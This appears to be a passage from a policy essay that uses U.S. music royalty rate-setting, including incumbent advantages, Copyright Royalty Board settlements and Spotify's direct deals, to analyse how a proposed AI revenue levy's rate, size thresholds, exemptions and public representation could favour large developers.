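Congress gave some older companies a more lasting advantage. A 1998 law made most new digital services pay the rate a willing buyer and seller would agree on. It let music services already operating and satellite radio companies already holding licences keep the older test, which considered fairness and disruption. In 2012 Music Choice paid 7.5 percent of revenue and Sirius XM paid 8 percent, while Pandora paid at least 25 percent, more than three times either rate.

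The older services' protected category met little opposition inside the rate-setting process. The Copyright Royalty Board adopted a settlement covering the older subscription services for 2008 to 2012 after receiving only one comment, from SoundExchange, in support. Pandora backed a 2012 bill that would have moved webcasters to the older test, but Congress did not pass it. Satellite radio kept its advantage until Congress changed the test in 2018. This is the clearest case of incumbents benefiting at others' expense, because many of the companies that faced the harsher test did not exist when Congress wrote it and so could not lobby against it.

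A company can also negotiate rates privately instead of relying on the tribunal. In early 2025 Spotify signed direct deals with Universal and then Warner, covering their song catalogues as well as their recordings. The terms are confidential. Boles reports that David Israelite, the head of the NMPA, compared Spotify's side deals with publishers to "a hostage exchange during a war". The statutory rate still applies to any publisher without a direct deal.

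His comparison reflects a real problem for the publishers left behind. Universal and Warner are among the publishers best able to pay for a rate case, and better private terms may leave them less interested in it. They still have some stake, because they fall back on the statutory rate if they cannot renew their deals. The deals may help smaller publishers if the judges accept them as evidence of what Spotify willingly pays. But the prices could reflect concessions on other matters, such as video rights, which the judges would have to separate out.

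### What incumbents contribute

The royalty system relies on large companies partly because they have information the judges need. Streaming services have the subscriber and revenue figures, and labels have the contracts. A songwriter can show that a 9.1-cent royalty has lost value since 2006, but not what a service could pay without losing money.

Settlements also save years. Phonorecords III, which the parties fought to the end, took more than seven years. In the next streaming case, the parties settled about ten months after their opening proposals, and DiMA's *CRB Phono IV Settlement Package* (2022) shows that they agreed to stop litigating while the judges considered the deal. Spotify had first proposed 10.5 percent of revenue and the publishers 20 percent. They settled on 15.1 percent, rising to 15.35 percent. About two months before the settlement, the judges had set 15.1 percent for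 2022, so each side could guess what a hearing would produce. That explains the rate better than its closeness to the midpoint of the two proposals.

Litigation can also be a poor use of songwriters' money. The NMPA and the labels said they had spent tens of millions of dollars between 2006 and 2008 fighting over the rate for physical copies and downloads, but the judges left it unchanged.

The argument is weaker on representation. In the Federal Register, the parties to the 2022 streaming settlement describe it as the consensus of "the vast majority of the market". That is probably accurate if measured by control of the songs, but it is weaker evidence that songwriters agree, especially when a publisher and a record label have the same owner. The judges seem to have taken this concern seriously, because they ordered the parties to certify their agreements or hand them over.

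### Who gains from the design of an AI levy

AI companies already take part in the debate over how much they should pay. Amodei's 3 percent would cost Anthropic money, as he says, but proposing a figure can still help a prospective payer, because it gives lawmakers a starting point and can make 10 percent look extreme. A flat share of revenue also takes a smaller share of profits from developers with high profit margins. OpenAI can support a public wealth fund without committing to a rate, because its proposal doesn't include one.

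None of this shows that 3 percent is the wrong rate. Developers know their own costs better than Congress does, and a chief executive who proposes a specific rate at least gives critics something to test. Lawmakers could ask for the margins and sales forecasts behind any rate a company proposes.

Size thresholds mostly help small developers, but their effect depends on how they are designed. The table compares two versions of a 3 percent levy with a threshold of $500 million in annual AI sales.

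| Annual AI sales | Levy on all sales once the company passes $500 million | Levy only on sales above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $600 million | $18 million | $3 million |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $285 million |

Under the first version, a company with $499 million of sales would owe about $15 million if it sold another $2 million, so it would have good reason to stop selling in December. The second version removes that jump, and the public would collect only slightly less from the largest developers. Either version needs a rule that combines the sales of related companies. Otherwise, a cloud company could divide its AI business among several subsidiaries, each with sales below $500 million.

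Large developers gain if there is no threshold, because compliance costs take a much larger share of small rivals' sales. If records and audits cost each company $2 million a year, that is 2 percent of sales for a company that sells $100 million of AI services and 0.02 percent for one that sells $10 billion.

An exemption for open-weight models would also help some large companies. Cuban would exempt open-source models from his token tax. This would benefit a volunteer who publishes a small model, but also a cloud company that charges customers to run a free one. The cloud company would avoid a levy that a developer selling its own closed model for the same work would have to pay. A narrower exemption could cover releasing a model and running it on one's own machines, but not selling access to it.

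Research exemptions raise a similar problem, since the largest developers run far bigger experiments than any university. If a levy counted every token a model processed, a loosely worded exemption could exclude most of a developer's internal use. Pandora bought a radio station to claim a lower rate, and a developer might likewise move experiments into a research institute it controls. Congress could limit the exemption to organisations that no AI company owns or directs.

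### A model law against AI taxes

Some opponents of AI levies want states to rule them out in advance. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and companies, drafts model bills for states to copy. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* would forbid taxes that apply to AI but not to comparable software. It would prohibit special taxes on computing power for AI, higher taxes on AI subscriptions than on other software subscriptions, and different tax treatment of income from AI. The bill also urges Congress to ban such taxes at the federal level.

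AI developers and their customers would gain most. Sellers of ordinary software would gain less, because a state could still raise money from AI by taxing all software equally, including theirs. A state law could not stop Congress from passing Casar's bill, and a later legislature could repeal the state law. A federal ban would be much stronger. Congress passed a similar ban in 1998, temporarily barring states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for special taxes, and made it permanent in 2016.

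Neutral taxes have an advantage, because nobody has to decide how much of an office suite counts as AI. But the model law rests on the assumption that AI and other software have the same effects, and there is not yet enough evidence on jobs to settle that. Casar and Weinberg want to tax AI because they expect it to replace workers and so reduce the payroll taxes employers pay. If they are right, a tax that treats a chatbot and a spreadsheet alike would not serve that purpose.

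### A seat for the public

Applied to an AI levy, the royalty rules on participation would exclude most of the people the levy is meant to help. The streaming services' motion quotes a 2003 rule under which a person who objects "solely on the basis of espoused public policy or consumer interest concerns" lacks a sufficient interest to participate. Under that rule, a worker who feared losing a job to AI could submit a comment but could not question a developer's economist.

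Congress could instead give a public advocate the right to take part in any proceeding that set a levy's rate or interpreted its terms. Many American states already have such offices to represent households in electricity rate cases. The advocate would need money for economists and access to confidential records under the same secrecy rules as the other parties' lawyers. A 3 percent levy on $200 billion of annual sales would raise $6 billion, and a tenth of 1 percent of that would provide $6 million a year.

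The advocate would not need a veto. Johnson could force the judges to examine the frozen rate because the law gave weight to a single participant's objection. A similar rule for an AI levy could require the agency to justify any settlement the advocate objected to. The parties could also be required to publish every related agreement. California pays the costs of outside groups that make a substantial contribution to its utility cases, and a similar arrangement would help organisations like the Society of Composers & Lyricists.

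An advocate would slow some decisions, though perhaps not by much. The second settlement over physical copies and downloads took seven months from filing to approval, and songwriters got a much better rate. A more serious risk is that the advocate's office would come to depend on the industry, for instance if its lawyers expected to work for AI companies afterwards. Congress could restrict such jobs for a few years after the lawyers leave. It could also let unions and small developers join cases, so that the public's side did not depend on one office.
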